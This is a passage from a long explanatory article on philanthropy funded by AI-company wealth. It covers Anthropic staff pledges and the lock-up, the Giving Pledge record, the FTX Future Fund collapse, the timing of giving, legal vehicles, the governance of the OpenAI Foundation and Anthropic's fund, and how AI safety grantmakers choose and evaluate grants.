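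About half the staff take part. TechCrunch's estimate of the pledges and the match implies that Anthropic adds an average of $2.30 for each dollar pledged. If that is right, roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock is on the three-for-one terms. The money therefore comes mainly from people who joined early, and newer recruits will add much less per person, even if they are just as generous.

The company pays its part in Class N shares, which have no votes but the same economic rights as ordinary shares. They generally turn into ordinary shares when the holder sells them to an unconnected buyer, so a charity should lose nothing by receiving them. Other shareholders bear the cost, as Weinberg points out in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. The match added $541 million to Anthropic's expenses in 2025, about 4% of its operating costs. Shareholders might press the company to offer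 new recruits even less, but withdrawing the match from people who pledged because of it would be much harder.

### When can they sell?

Anthropic's insiders have agreed to a lock-up that restricts both sales and gifts of their shares. Buyers of newly listed shares usually want such an agreement so that insiders do not all sell at once. For most holders it lasts 180 days from 18 November, until about 17 May 2027, but it could end sooner if the company has published its first-quarter results. The founders must wait longer, though they may be able to release part of their holdings after about 180 days.

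In the meantime, employees with large pledges can do little about changes in the price. If the price falls, a charity that has budgeted for a specific dollar amount has no claim to the shortfall.

The end of the lock-up will also be the first real test of whether these donors follow through. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, a provider of donor-advised funds that works with Anthropic, told Pollard that people in AI can already see the technology's effects and are "giving now". Nash's business depends on such gifts, and nobody can yet check his claim against what employees do once they can trade their shares freely.

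### What happened to earlier pledges?

The Giving Pledge, whose signers promise at least half their wealth to charity, is the closest precedent for the founders' promise. Its organisers call it a moral commitment and cannot enforce it.

The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank that campaigns for higher taxes on the rich, reviewed the pledge in 2025, fifteen years after its launch. By then 256 individuals, couples and families had signed. The institute focused on the 57 American signers from 2010. Of those still living, it judged that only Laura and John Arnold, who made their money from a hedge fund, had already given away enough to meet the pledge. Of 22 American signers who had died, eight had met it.

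Thirty-two of the original 57 signers were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had risen by 283% since 2010, or 166% after inflation. Before inflation, that is about 9% a year, even after their giving. At that rate, a donor could give away 5% of their fortune every year and still get richer. The review also estimated that about 80% of what the original signers had given went to private foundations, many of which pay out slowly.

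The Giving Pledge called the review misleading and said it relied on incomplete data and left out significant forms of giving. Some of this criticism is fair. Many rich people give anonymously or through companies that publish nothing. The pledge also allows signers to give in their wills, so a living signer who has given little has not yet broken it. The wealth figures cover only current billionaires, so they leave out anyone who gave away enough to drop below that line.

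These defences are weaker for signers who have died, because they have no more time to give. The success rate of eight in 22 may be somewhat too low, since outsiders cannot trace every bequest, but only a great many untraced gifts would make it a good record. Some signers do start early. Moskovitz and Tuna hired staff to find grants within a few years of signing, but most signers built nothing comparable.

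Some of the pledge's best-known supporters have left or amended it. Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, left in 2024. Larry Ellison of Oracle said in 2025 that he was amending his pledge, and he now puts much of his effort into his own research institute. Fore writes that Peter Thiel reportedly urged Musk to leave as well, arguing that Bill Gates would otherwise give the money to "left-wing nonprofits". Dario Amodei complained in his January essay that many rich people in technology had come to see philanthropy as "inevitably fraudulent or useless". Donors whose friends think that way risk little disapproval if they quietly drop a pledge.

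The Anthropic founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, compared with half under the Giving Pledge. But under either pledge, a founder can give nothing for thirty years without breaking the promise. Whether the Anthropic founders move shares to a charity in the first year after the lock-up ends will be a better sign of their intentions.

### The FTX collapse

Giving Pledge signers have mostly disappointed charities by giving slowly. The FTX Future Fund made grants extremely quickly, but charities suffered when the money behind it turned out not to exist.

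Sam Bankman-Fried's fund aimed to give at least $100 million in 2022 and perhaps as much as $1 billion. In its first four months it made 262 grants and investments. It moved this quickly partly because it gave budgets to outside "regrantors", who could recommend grants to people they knew. Their recommendations accounted for well over half of the awards. By September the fund had committed about $160 million but had not paid all of it.

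In early November customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX, and the exchange could not repay them. Bankman-Fried had let his trading firm, Alameda Research, use customers' money. The Future Fund's whole team resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

Recipients still waiting for money had often already hired staff, signed leases or left other jobs. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, invited applications from groups that had lost funding, but it could not replace all the lost money. It also raised its standard for new grants because there was less money in the field. Some projects closed or shrank.

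Recipients who had been paid risked having to return the money. US bankruptcy law lets the managers of an insolvent company recover gifts it made in the two years before it failed, even from people who did nothing wrong, because the company got nothing of equal value in return. The Future Fund operated entirely within that period. In December 2022 FTX's new managers asked recipients to return the money voluntarily and warned that passing it on to another charity would not protect them from a claim.

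Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, the total it had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, a small AI safety group, chose to return $1.25 million, which it thought morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. Smaller recipients had to decide whether to spend money they might later have to repay, and many had to pay for legal advice or leave the money unspent for months.

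FTX's customers eventually did better than expected. Under a plan that a court approved in October 2024, most were due to receive about 118% of what their accounts had been worth when FTX failed, though they missed the later rise in cryptocurrency prices. Part of the money came from FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic, which the managers sold in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

Effective altruism's reputation also suffered. Bankman-Fried had presented his fortune as a way to do good, and William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, had encouraged him to earn money in order to give it away and later advised the Future Fund. TIME reported in 2023 that former colleagues had warned the movement's leaders about Bankman-Fried's conduct years before the collapse. Critics argued that a movement devoted to careful evidence had failed to examine its largest new donor. Defenders replied that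 professional investors with far more access to FTX's accounts had also missed the fraud. That is a reasonable defense on the fraud itself, but a less convincing one on the earlier warnings, which concerned Bankman-Fried's character and management and did not require access to any accounts.

It is hard to measure how long the damage lasted. Pollard reports that the movement's ideas are "rebounding" in the technology circles now coming into money. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, told him that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

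Unlike Bankman-Fried, Anthropic's donors hold their wealth in shares of a listed company that publishes audited accounts, and thousands of investors set the share price every day. If that price collapsed, charities would generally keep the money they had already received, because a market fall does not allow anyone to reclaim past gifts made by a solvent donor. Charities that hire people based on unpaid pledges could still be hurt, much as charities were in 2022. A charity can protect itself by counting a pledge as income only once it has the money or at least a binding contract.

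### Should donors give now or wait?

The first argument for waiting to give is that invested money compounds. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia when he died in 1790, on condition that the cities let much of the money grow for 200 years. By 1990 the two funds were together worth about $6.5 million. The economist Philip Trammell has argued that a donor who cares about future people as much as present ones should often invest now and give later. Most people are impatient and will pay to have money sooner, so a patient donor can earn interest from them and eventually do more good. A donor who waits may also learn which projects work.

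Against this, the money may never be given, and it may do less good later on. A simple formula brings these considerations together. Waiting one year multiplies the good a gift does by

(1 + g) × (1 − h) × (1 − d)

where g is the growth of the assets, h is the chance during the year that the donor changes course or loses the money for good, and d is the fall in how much good each dollar does. Take growth of 7% and a 2% chance of losing the gift. If a dollar stays equally useful, the result is 1.05, and waiting is worth 5% more. If a dollar loses 15% of its usefulness each year, the result is 0.89, and waiting wastes 11% of the gift's value.

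For AI safety, most of the disagreement is about d. People who expect the most dangerous AI systems within a few years think that money given in 2035 could come too late to matter. The jump in funding that may come in 2028 is another reason to give early. People who expect slower progress see less urgency, and some worry that a rush of grants will pay for weak projects. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

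Another argument for waiting applies particularly to AI shares. They will probably be worth most if AI advances very quickly, which is also when the world might most need safety work. A donor who keeps them would then have more money when it is more useful, an approach some philanthropists call mission hedging. But research takes years, so money that arrives in the middle of a crisis may buy very little. Waiting therefore suits emergency spending better than training or basic research.

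Once the lock-up ends, donors who are not ready to grant everything at once can move shares into a donor-advised fund and have them sold there, instead of keeping them. This protects the gift from a change of heart, a personal bankruptcy or a collapse in one company's stock, and gives the donor time to choose recipients. But the donor may never choose any. A public timetable, such as granting a fifth of the account each year, would reduce that risk, although the donor could break it without penalty.

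For AI safety, the arguments on balance favour making a substantial share of grants early and keeping some money for unforeseen opportunities. A donor who thinks rapid AI progress is very unlikely could reasonably keep more.

Some older donors are already acting as if the new money will come. When Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell in July, it said it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". If Coefficient is right, spending faster now helps people sooner with little downside. But if Anthropic's donors give as slowly as most Giving Pledge signers have, the charities that expanded on Coefficient's money will have to find someone else to pay for their larger budgets.

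## Who controls the money once it is set aside?

Company directors mainly control more than half of the new AI money. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, seven of the OpenAI Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, and Anthropic's board controls the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. At December prices, these two pools hold $317 billion of the $563 billion total. The foundation is a charity that two state attorneys general supervise, but the fund is a subsidiary of a listed company and has very few legal duties to the public.

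### What the law requires of each vehicle

Most of the rules come from the Internal Revenue Code, the federal tax law. Besides the four vehicles already described, the table includes the public charity, which typically raises money from many donors instead of one family.

| | Private foundation | Public charity | Donor-advised fund | Philanthropic LLC | 501(c)(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Its board, often the donor's family | Its board | Legally the charity that runs the account, in practice the donor | Its owner | Its board |
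| Minimum yearly payout | 5% of investment assets | None | None | None | None |
| Public record | Tax return with all grants and large donors | Tax return with larger grants, but no donors' names | The charity's combined grants, not those of each account | Almost nothing | Tax return, but no donors' names |
| Lobbying | In effect banned | Allowed within limits | Within the charity's limits | Allowed | Allowed without limit |
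| Election spending | Banned | Banned | Banned | Allowed | Allowed if it is not the main activity |
| Yearly limit on an individual's deduction | 30% of income for cash, 20% for listed shares | 60% for cash, 30% for listed shares | Same as a public charity | No deduction until the LLC gives to a charity | No deduction |
| Who can intervene | Tax authority, state attorney general | Tax authority, state attorney general | Tax authority, state attorney general | Its owners, and regulators under ordinary business and election law | Tax authority, state attorney general, election regulators |

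The deduction matters less to the founders of AI companies than to most donors. A founder who earns $1 billion a year and gives $10 billion of listed shares to a public charity can deduct $300 million that year and in each of the next five, which saves roughly $0.6 billion in tax. Selling the shares instead would cost about $2.4 billion in federal capital gains tax if the founder got them for almost nothing. A gift to a 501(c)(4) usually avoids the capital gains tax too, so a very rich donor who prefers a politically active group loses only the smaller of the two tax benefits.

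The charity that runs a donor-advised fund legally owns the assets, but it nearly always follows the donor's advice because it would otherwise lose customers. Emily and Malcolm Fairbairn, who ran a hedge fund, sued the provider Fidelity Charitable in 2018 because they thought it had sold their donated shares too fast and at a poor price. After a trial, the court ruled for Fidelity Charitable in 2021. Anthropic employees who give shares this way may likewise have little say over when the charity sells them.

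The choice of vehicle also affects what outsiders can find out. If the unnamed non-profit that received Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic shares is a private foundation, it has to name them as donors in its public tax return, but if it is a public charity or a 501(c)(4), it can leave their names out.

If a charity misuses its money, the people it exists to help usually cannot sue. The state attorney general represents them, so enforcement depends largely on whether that office has the staff and political will to act.

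### Three rules for private foundations

A foundation must spend about 5% of the average value of its investments for each year by the end of the following year. Reasonable running costs count toward this payout, and so do grants to donor-advised funds. Those funds have no payout deadline of their own, so a foundation can meet the requirement while the money sits in one unspent. If the foundation falls short, it owes a 30% tax on the missing amount.

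The ban on self-dealing stops a foundation from doing business with its insiders, even at a fair price. Insiders include its main donors, its managers, their close relatives and any company in which these people together hold more than 35% of the votes. A foundation cannot buy shares from its founder or lend the founder money, though it can pay reasonable salaries. An insider who breaks the rule owes 10% of the sum involved for each year the deal stands, and 200% if they fail to undo it.

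This ban would restrict AI donors less than one might expect. Each Anthropic co-founder owns about 1.4% of the company, so Anthropic would probably not count as an insider of a co-founder's foundation, which could then buy computing time from the company. Because the rule covers transactions, it also generally would not stop a founder's foundation from paying for research that affects the value of the founder's remaining shares.

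The third rule, on business holdings, generally bars a foundation and its insiders from together owning more than 20% of a company's voting shares, or 35% if outsiders control the company. A foundation that receives too many shares as a gift has five years to sell the excess. Congress passed the rule in 1969, when many families were using foundations to keep control of their companies while avoiding tax. It extended the rule to donor-advised funds in 2006.

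A foundation that owns less than 2% of a company is exempt from the limit on business holdings, so each Anthropic founder could put all their pledged shares into a separate foundation and keep them there indefinitely. If the seven founders pooled their pledges, the joint foundation would own about 8% of Anthropic. It might then have to count the special share that gives the founders 50.1% of the general vote, which could force it to sell shares.

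None of these three rules applies to an LLC. A founder who moves shares into an LLC they own has not given anything away yet and can take the money back. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, is the best-known donor to choose an LLC. Such donors forgo an immediate tax deduction, which is some evidence that they want flexibility more than a tax break.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI but appoints the company's entire board, because its Class N stock carries the sole right to appoint directors (Anthropic's shares of the same name carry almost no votes). The foundation can also remove directors, and the company cannot change its mission or sell itself without the foundation's written consent.

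OpenAI originally planned to end the non-profit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, so the attorneys general of both states could object. OpenAI changed the plan after they intervened, and in October 2025 both allowed the new version to proceed with conditions.

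Many of the conditions are about safety. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not the interests of stockholders. The foundation's safety committee can order the company to halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings.

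Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the company must also give the foundation reasonable access to its research, models and staff free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. If the foundation wants to support safety research, it could therefore offer grantees help that no other donor can.

The attorneys general can monitor the foundation, but they did not obtain a veto over its decisions. The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or the loss of its right to appoint directors. California can hire experts to study the proposal at the foundation's expense and keeps its ordinary power to go to court. But the memorandum leaves the foundation's board free to give up the Class N stock.

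#### How independent is the foundation?

When the restructuring took effect, all of the foundation's eight directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have a second foundation director who is not on the company's board. An eight-member foundation board could meet that condition and still share six directors with the company.

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, thinks this makes the foundation's control "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business. He expects the non-profit to behave like a corporate foundation that serves the company's interests.

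One large counterexample is from November 2023, when the non-profit's board used its power to fire Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. But nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Directors who remember that episode may hesitate to confront the company again, whatever their legal rights.

OpenAI sees the close connection as a strength, arguing in *Built to benefit everyone* that the structure makes its mission and its commercial success advance together. A more valuable company does leave the foundation more money for grants, but the foundation may also lose billions of dollars if the safety committee halts an important model. The conditions are meant to address this conflict by requiring directors to ignore money when they decide on safety. They also require yearly training for directors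 who sit on both boards, although the company's own compliance officer helps provide it.

A fully separate board would be more independent but would know less about the company it is meant to oversee, so some overlap is reasonable. The need for that knowledge makes it hard to justify sharing six of eight directors, particularly when the same board also chooses grants that may go to OpenAI's critics.

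#### How much must it give away?

At present, nothing. The foundation is a public charity, and none of the 28 clauses in the California memorandum sets a minimum for grants.

This may change as the foundation sells shares. To remain a public charity, an organisation like this normally has to receive at least a third of its support from the public, measured over five years. Interest and dividends count towards total support but not towards the public's share. If the foundation sold $10 billion of stock and earned 4% a year on the proceeds, it would have $400 million of annual investment income and need about $200 million a year from the public to meet the one-third threshold. A charity this rich may struggle to raise that much. A more lenient test has a 10% threshold, but Berger's suspicion that the charity will eventually become a private foundation is plausible.

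The limit on business holdings would then cause more trouble than the payout requirement. The foundation's 26% stake already exceeds the 20% limit, and the law measures voting shares by the power to elect directors, which the foundation holds entirely. The attorneys general insisted that the foundation keep control of the company, which is what Congress wrote the rule to prevent.

The foundation could try to escape the limit by arguing that OpenAI is a "functionally related business", one whose ordinary work serves the charity's purpose. The argument has some merit, because the company and the foundation have the same mission. But shares in a functionally related business are also excluded from the 5% calculation. If the argument succeeded, the foundation could keep control of OpenAI without having to pay out 5% of the value of its stake, or $11 billion, each year.

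For now, how much the OpenAI Foundation gives depends on its own promises. When the restructuring closed, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, said the foundation would grant $25 billion for health and for protection against AI's risks, but gave no time frame. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026), the foundation's March plan for at least $1 billion covered one year and included jobs and community programmes as well as life sciences and AI resilience.

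It approved $1 billion in the eight months to early December, which is roughly in line with the March plan. At that pace, though, it would take almost 17 years to reach the $25 billion, compared with a little over two years under a 5% rule at the current valuation.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Because the board may add up to 2% to the fund's initial 5% each time the share price rises by half, both the percentage and the value of each share can grow. After two such rises the company is worth 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as much, and the fund can own 9% of it:

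9% × 2.25 = 20.25% of the company's original value

The original stake was 5%, so the fund's holding would be worth about four times what it was at the start. The table shows this in dollars, starting from the listing price and ignoring changes in the total number of shares.

| Share price | Fund's stake if the board adds the full 2% each time | Value of the stake | Value with no additions |
|---|---|---|---|
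| $83.00 | 5% | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| $124.50 | 7% | $148 billion | $105 billion |
| $186.75 | 9% | $285 billion | $158 billion |

By the second step, the additions would make up $127 billion of the $285 billion. They are also optional. At the first step alone, the directors would have to choose to set aside about $42 billion of stock, perhaps while investors were urging them to spend on computing power instead.

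Setting shares aside in this way costs investors little at first. Anthropic owns the fund, so it in effect holds its own shares. A company is no richer for owning its own shares, since it could issue new ones, and Delaware law does not let it vote them through a subsidiary. Other stockholders bear the cost only when the fund sells the shares or gives them to an outsider, which is also when the public starts to benefit. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) quotes Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, who similarly called the announcement "more of an intention to do things in the future".

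#### Who decides?

Control of the fund depends on who elects Anthropic's board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the directors, four of seven according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Stockholders elect the other three, and the founders have 50.1% of that vote. The trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit, and existing trustees choose new ones.

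On paper, this makes the fund more independent of the founders than their own pledges are. But Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. If that is right, the trust can guide the fund only while the founders and most of the staff accept its judgement. None of these groups represents the people who might receive the money.

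#### Why an LLC?

Anthropic says it chose an LLC over a charity to allow "adjustability between different forms of giving", such as grants and direct payments. A charity can also pay individuals, but it has to show that they are in need or that the payment serves some other charitable purpose. GiveDirectly, for example, is a charity that sends cash to poor households. Mittendorf told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that a charity could not make payouts to individuals like those an LLC can make, which is too strong as a general rule. But a charity might struggle to justify sending money to every laid-off programmer, including those with large savings.

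There may be a second reason, which Anthropic has not given. A private foundation with 5% of Anthropic would exceed the 2% exemption, and it might have to count the founders' special voting share alongside its own. It could then have to sell most of its stake within about five years, which would defeat a plan to let the stake grow with the company. The self-dealing rule would also stop the foundation from buying Anthropic's products, because Anthropic would be its main donor.

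Tax does not seem to be the motive. Anthropic can claim a deduction only when the shares reach a charity, not when it moves them into its own subsidiary. Federal law also caps a company's yearly deduction at 10% of its taxable income. A company with $10 billion of taxable income could therefore deduct at most $1 billion that year, which is small compared with this fund.

Critics object that Anthropic gets credit for generosity while keeping the shares and avoiding the duties of a foundation. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor who often criticises AI companies, complained that it was "still holding control and resisting disclosure". Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but found the plan too abstract to judge. He urged the fund to support existing effective non-profits, and warned against the "arrogance" of earlier technology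 donors who thought business success had taught them how to give.

Anthropic might want an LLC for its flexibility, but that does not explain the lack of disclosure. An LLC can publish every grant, adopt a 5% minimum and appoint outside directors if its owner wants it to, so Anthropic could answer most of the criticism without changing the fund's legal form.

None of the fund's Anthropic equity may go to lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad. The law does not impose this limit. It is a company promise, so a later board might be able to drop it. The limit also covers only the fund, and Anthropic has separately donated to Public First Action, a political group.

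#### What is still missing?

It is unclear whether stockholders approved the gift of shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) still listed their approval as a requirement on 26 October, the day Anthropic told regulators it had already made the gift. The founders and employees owned a good deal of the voting stock before the listing, so a vote would probably have passed easily.

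When Anthropic announced the fund, it did not name any recipients, give a payment schedule or identify any overseers below the board. It promised more details about the fund's governance in the coming months, along with a public benefit report.

If those rules are weak, few people could challenge them in court. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public benefit against profit. Under Delaware law, stockholders can sue directors who fail to do so, and in a listed company they need only $2 million of shares between them. But the directors owe no such duty to the public, so workers who had hoped for payments from the fund would have no claim. The investors who can sue are also people whose own shares lose value when the fund gives its shares away.

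## How do these donors choose grants, and can anyone tell whether a grant worked?

The law mostly lets donors and their grantmakers choose recipients. Donors who fund malaria nets can estimate the cost of saving a life and correct the estimate as new data come in, but those who fund AI safety research have to guess the most important number, the chance that the work prevents a catastrophe. Coefficient Giving is nevertheless on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety and security in 2026, based on arguments, expert opinion and indirect signs of progress.

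### From a cause to a grant

Coefficient picks causes before it picks charities. Like many effective altruists, its staff ask how much harm a problem could do (importance), how little other people spend on it (neglectedness) and how far extra money would help (tractability). One common way to combine the three is to multiply them:

good done per extra dollar = good done by solving 1% of the problem × percentage of the problem solved by a 1% rise in spending × percentage rise in spending per extra dollar

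Because of the last term, a gift counts for more where few others give. A $1 million grant raises spending by 10% in a field that spends $10 million a year, but by only 0.1% in one that spends $1 billion. When Semafor asked Alexander Berger why Coefficient does not spend more on protecting American democracy, he said the problem is less neglected than others. He explained the early interest in AI similarly, saying his colleagues thought an enormous outcome deserved attention even if it was unlikely, and hardly anyone else was paying for the work.

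Coefficient's commitments for this year alone exceed what the whole field spent in roughly its first decade. As funding grows, the case for the next grant depends less on neglectedness and more on tractability, the hardest of the three criteria to estimate.

In principle, Coefficient shifts money between its funds until the last dollar in each does the same amount of good. But nobody has a common measure of the good done by malaria nets and AI research, so Coefficient also divides its budget between "worldviews", sets of beliefs about questions such as how much future people matter. Berger admits in his annual letter that some of these budget decisions remain zero-sum.

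AI safety grantmakers both invite applications and seek out projects. The *TAIS RFP* (2025) from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient, described 21 areas of technical research, marked its favourites with a star and warned that some others would face a high bar. The call helped raise Coefficient's technical safety grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 awards. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* explains that grantmakers also recruit people to found new organisations.

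Very few people make these judgements. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year.

### What GiveWell can count

GiveWell works with far better data. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) carries a running tally of about 474 million nets funded and 853 million people protected, or 1.8 people per net. A simplified calculation with round numbers turns such counts into a cost per life:

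1. A net costs $5 to buy and deliver, so $10,000 pays for 2,000 nets, which cover 3,600 people.
2. About 600 of those people are children under five. If 1.2% of them would otherwise die each year, about 14 would die during the two years that a net lasts.
3. Randomised trials in Africa found that nets cut deaths among young children by about 17%, so the nets save roughly 2.4 lives.
4. Each life therefore costs about $4,100.

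GiveWell's actual models include many more adjustments, such as for mosquitoes that resist the insecticide and for the chance that another donor would have paid. In recent years, its estimates for its top charities have ranged from roughly $3,000 to $5,500 per life saved. Reasonable people could disagree with any of these figures by half, but a survey or a trial can correct most of the inputs. GiveWell directed $397 million last year on the basis of such estimates.

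### Paying for many failures

Hits-based giving accepts many failures in exchange for a few very large successes. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* compares this with venture capital, where a few winners pay for many failed start-ups, and gives the example of a niche policy proposal that governments will probably ignore but might adopt. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued for this approach in 2016. One of his examples was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, which greatly increased harvests in poor countries.

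The approach makes it hard to tell good judgement from bad. Suppose a skilled funder makes 20 grants, each with a 5% chance of a huge success. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If an unskilled funder makes 20 grants with a 1% chance each, the chance that all fail is 82%. Twenty failures are therefore only about 2.3 times as likely for the unskilled funder, so they are weak evidence of poor judgement.

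If a grant prevents an extinction, nobody can observe the disaster it averted, whereas venture capitalists find out when a company succeeds. A grantmaker writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review argues that the potential upside of such grants can more than make up for the lost chance to learn. The grantmaker used to advise against the middle ground, such as policy advocacy and scientific research, where feedback is loose and the upside is smaller, but now thinks funders can find excellent grants there too.

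### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund turns opinions into grants

Jaan Tallinn's fund uses a more formal method, the "S-process" (S for simulation). Several recommenders each read the applications and draw a curve for every applicant, showing how much good the first dollar would do, how many dollars the applicant could use, and how fast the value falls in between. Tallinn also draws curves to show how much he wants to rely on each recommender. Software then allocates the money in small steps, with each recommender's next $1,000 going to whichever applicant that person values most at that point.

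Suppose one recommender has $160,000 to allocate between two applicants. The recommender values the first dollar to Applicant A at 10 and each additional dollar at steadily less, reaching zero at $100,000. For Applicant B, the value starts at 6 and reaches zero at $300,000. The software gives the first $40,000 to A, which brings the value of another dollar to A down to 6, equal to B's first dollar. It then divides the rest so that the two values stay equal as they fall. A ends up with $60,000 and B with $100,000, and an extra dollar to either is worth 4. A still keeps its $60,000 if a second recommender thinks A is worthless.

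This means one strong supporter can matter more than broad approval. In 2025, twelve recommenders in three groups, the Main, Fairness and Freedom tracks, recommended $34.33 million in total, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The fund had expected $10–20 million. SecureDNA, which screens orders of synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences, received $1.42 million from the Main Track, $77,000 from Freedom and nothing from Fairness. PIBBSS, which runs research fellowships, received $12,000 from the Main Track and about $1 million from Freedom. MATS, the training programme that Coefficient presents as one of its best early bets, received $289,000, all from the Main Track.

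Some of these gaps arose because the tracks had different aims and budgets, and a few have procedural explanations. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $1.56 million from the Freedom Track and only $46,000 from the Main Track. But two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run the institute, and the process has barred recommenders from funding organisations where they have a conflict of interest. Even so, informed people who read the same applications disagreed widely about where money would do good.

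The method lets one enthusiastic recommender fund an unusual idea that a committee would vote down, whether the idea is good or bad. It also favours applicants who ask for a lot, since their curves reach zero later. The arithmetic makes each opinion explicit, which helps recommenders find and discuss their disagreements, but it cannot make the opinions more accurate.

### The price of a 1% chance

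The same limit applies to any attempt to put a price on reducing existential risk. Take a hypothetical grant of $10 million that has a 1% chance of cutting the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is

8.2 billion × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 8,200

and each costs about $1,220, much less than GiveWell's charities need. The table changes only the chance that the grant works.

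| Chance that the grant works | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,200 | $1,220 |
| 0.25% | 2,050 | $4,880 |
| 0.1% | 820 | $12,200 |
| 0.01% | 82 | $122,000 |

The grant is about as good as malaria nets at 0.25%, but at 0.01% saving a life would cost at least 22 times as much as it does through GiveWell's top charities. Sensible people could choose either figure for the same research proposal, and no data could show who was right.

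Extinction happens at most once, so there are no past cases from which to estimate a rate. Experiments cannot measure a grant's effect either, because detecting a fall in extinction risk from 10% to 9.99% with the reliability that medical trials usually aim for would require about 140 million Earths with the grant and another 140 million without it.

The calculation also leaves out the chance of doing harm. If the 1% chance of helping comes with a 0.9% chance of raising the risk by the same amount, the net benefit is 820 lives and the cost is $12,200 per life. This is a realistic worry in AI, where research meant to make systems safer can also make them more useful and speed up their development.

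Longtermists would also count future generations. If extinction would prevent the lives of 100 times as many people as are alive now, the cost at a 0.01% chance drops from $122,000 to about $1,200. A donor who takes this view can justify a grant with a tiny chance of success, while a donor who cares only about people alive today will think the money is wasted. For people deciding between the two views, the calculation is mainly useful for showing that the donors disagree about whether to count future generations.

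### Papers, careers, laws and expert opinion

Grantmakers look instead for results they can observe within a few years. Each of these substitutes measures something real, and each can go wrong.

The usual evidence that a research grant worked is that other researchers build on the resulting paper. But citations come largely from a small community funded by the same few donors, and an influential paper doesn't necessarily make AI safer. For example, Geoffrey Irving, now the head of Resolution, helped establish training AI systems on human ratings of their answers as a way to align them. Companies use this technique widely, so the research was very successful by this measure. But it also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell to hundreds of millions of people, and some safety researchers think the resulting commercial race did more harm than the technique did good.

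The main evidence on whether training programmes work is their alumni's careers. Eighty per cent of MATS alumni work in the field, but MATS admits only 4–7% of applicants, so this may partly reflect whom it picks. The useful figure is the counterfactual effect, which is how much higher that share is than it would have been without the programme. MATS could estimate this by comparing the later careers of applicants it only just accepted with those of applicants it only just rejected. If 70% of the rejected group also ended up in the field, the programme would have raised the share by about ten percentage points.

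A project's goal can also change after it is funded. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, a blog's follow-up on its own small grants, describes a team that won a grant to work on clinical trials, switched to AI safety after GPT-4 came out, and later contributed to research at Anthropic. The blog's author almost always approves of such switches but wonders what the original project might have achieved. A funder who counts any good outcome as a success, whether or not it was planned, will report few failures.

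The most obvious sign that a policy grant worked is a new law. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* opens with a model case from 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up with 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on proliferation, whose report helped persuade Congress to pay for securing the weapons. But the senators behind the law were already worried about the weapons, and funders remember this report because it worked, unlike hundreds of others. In AI policy, it is often unclear which laws would reduce the danger, so grantmakers have to judge their work by intermediate goals that may turn out to be the wrong ones.

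That leaves expert review, which is how governments choose most scientific grants. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues tested it in 2018 by having 43 experienced reviewers score 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and found virtually no agreement between reviewers about the same application. Medical reviewers at least have decades of results to learn from. In AI safety, Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants. Many of the experts they consult depend on the same funders.

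### What have the funders reported?

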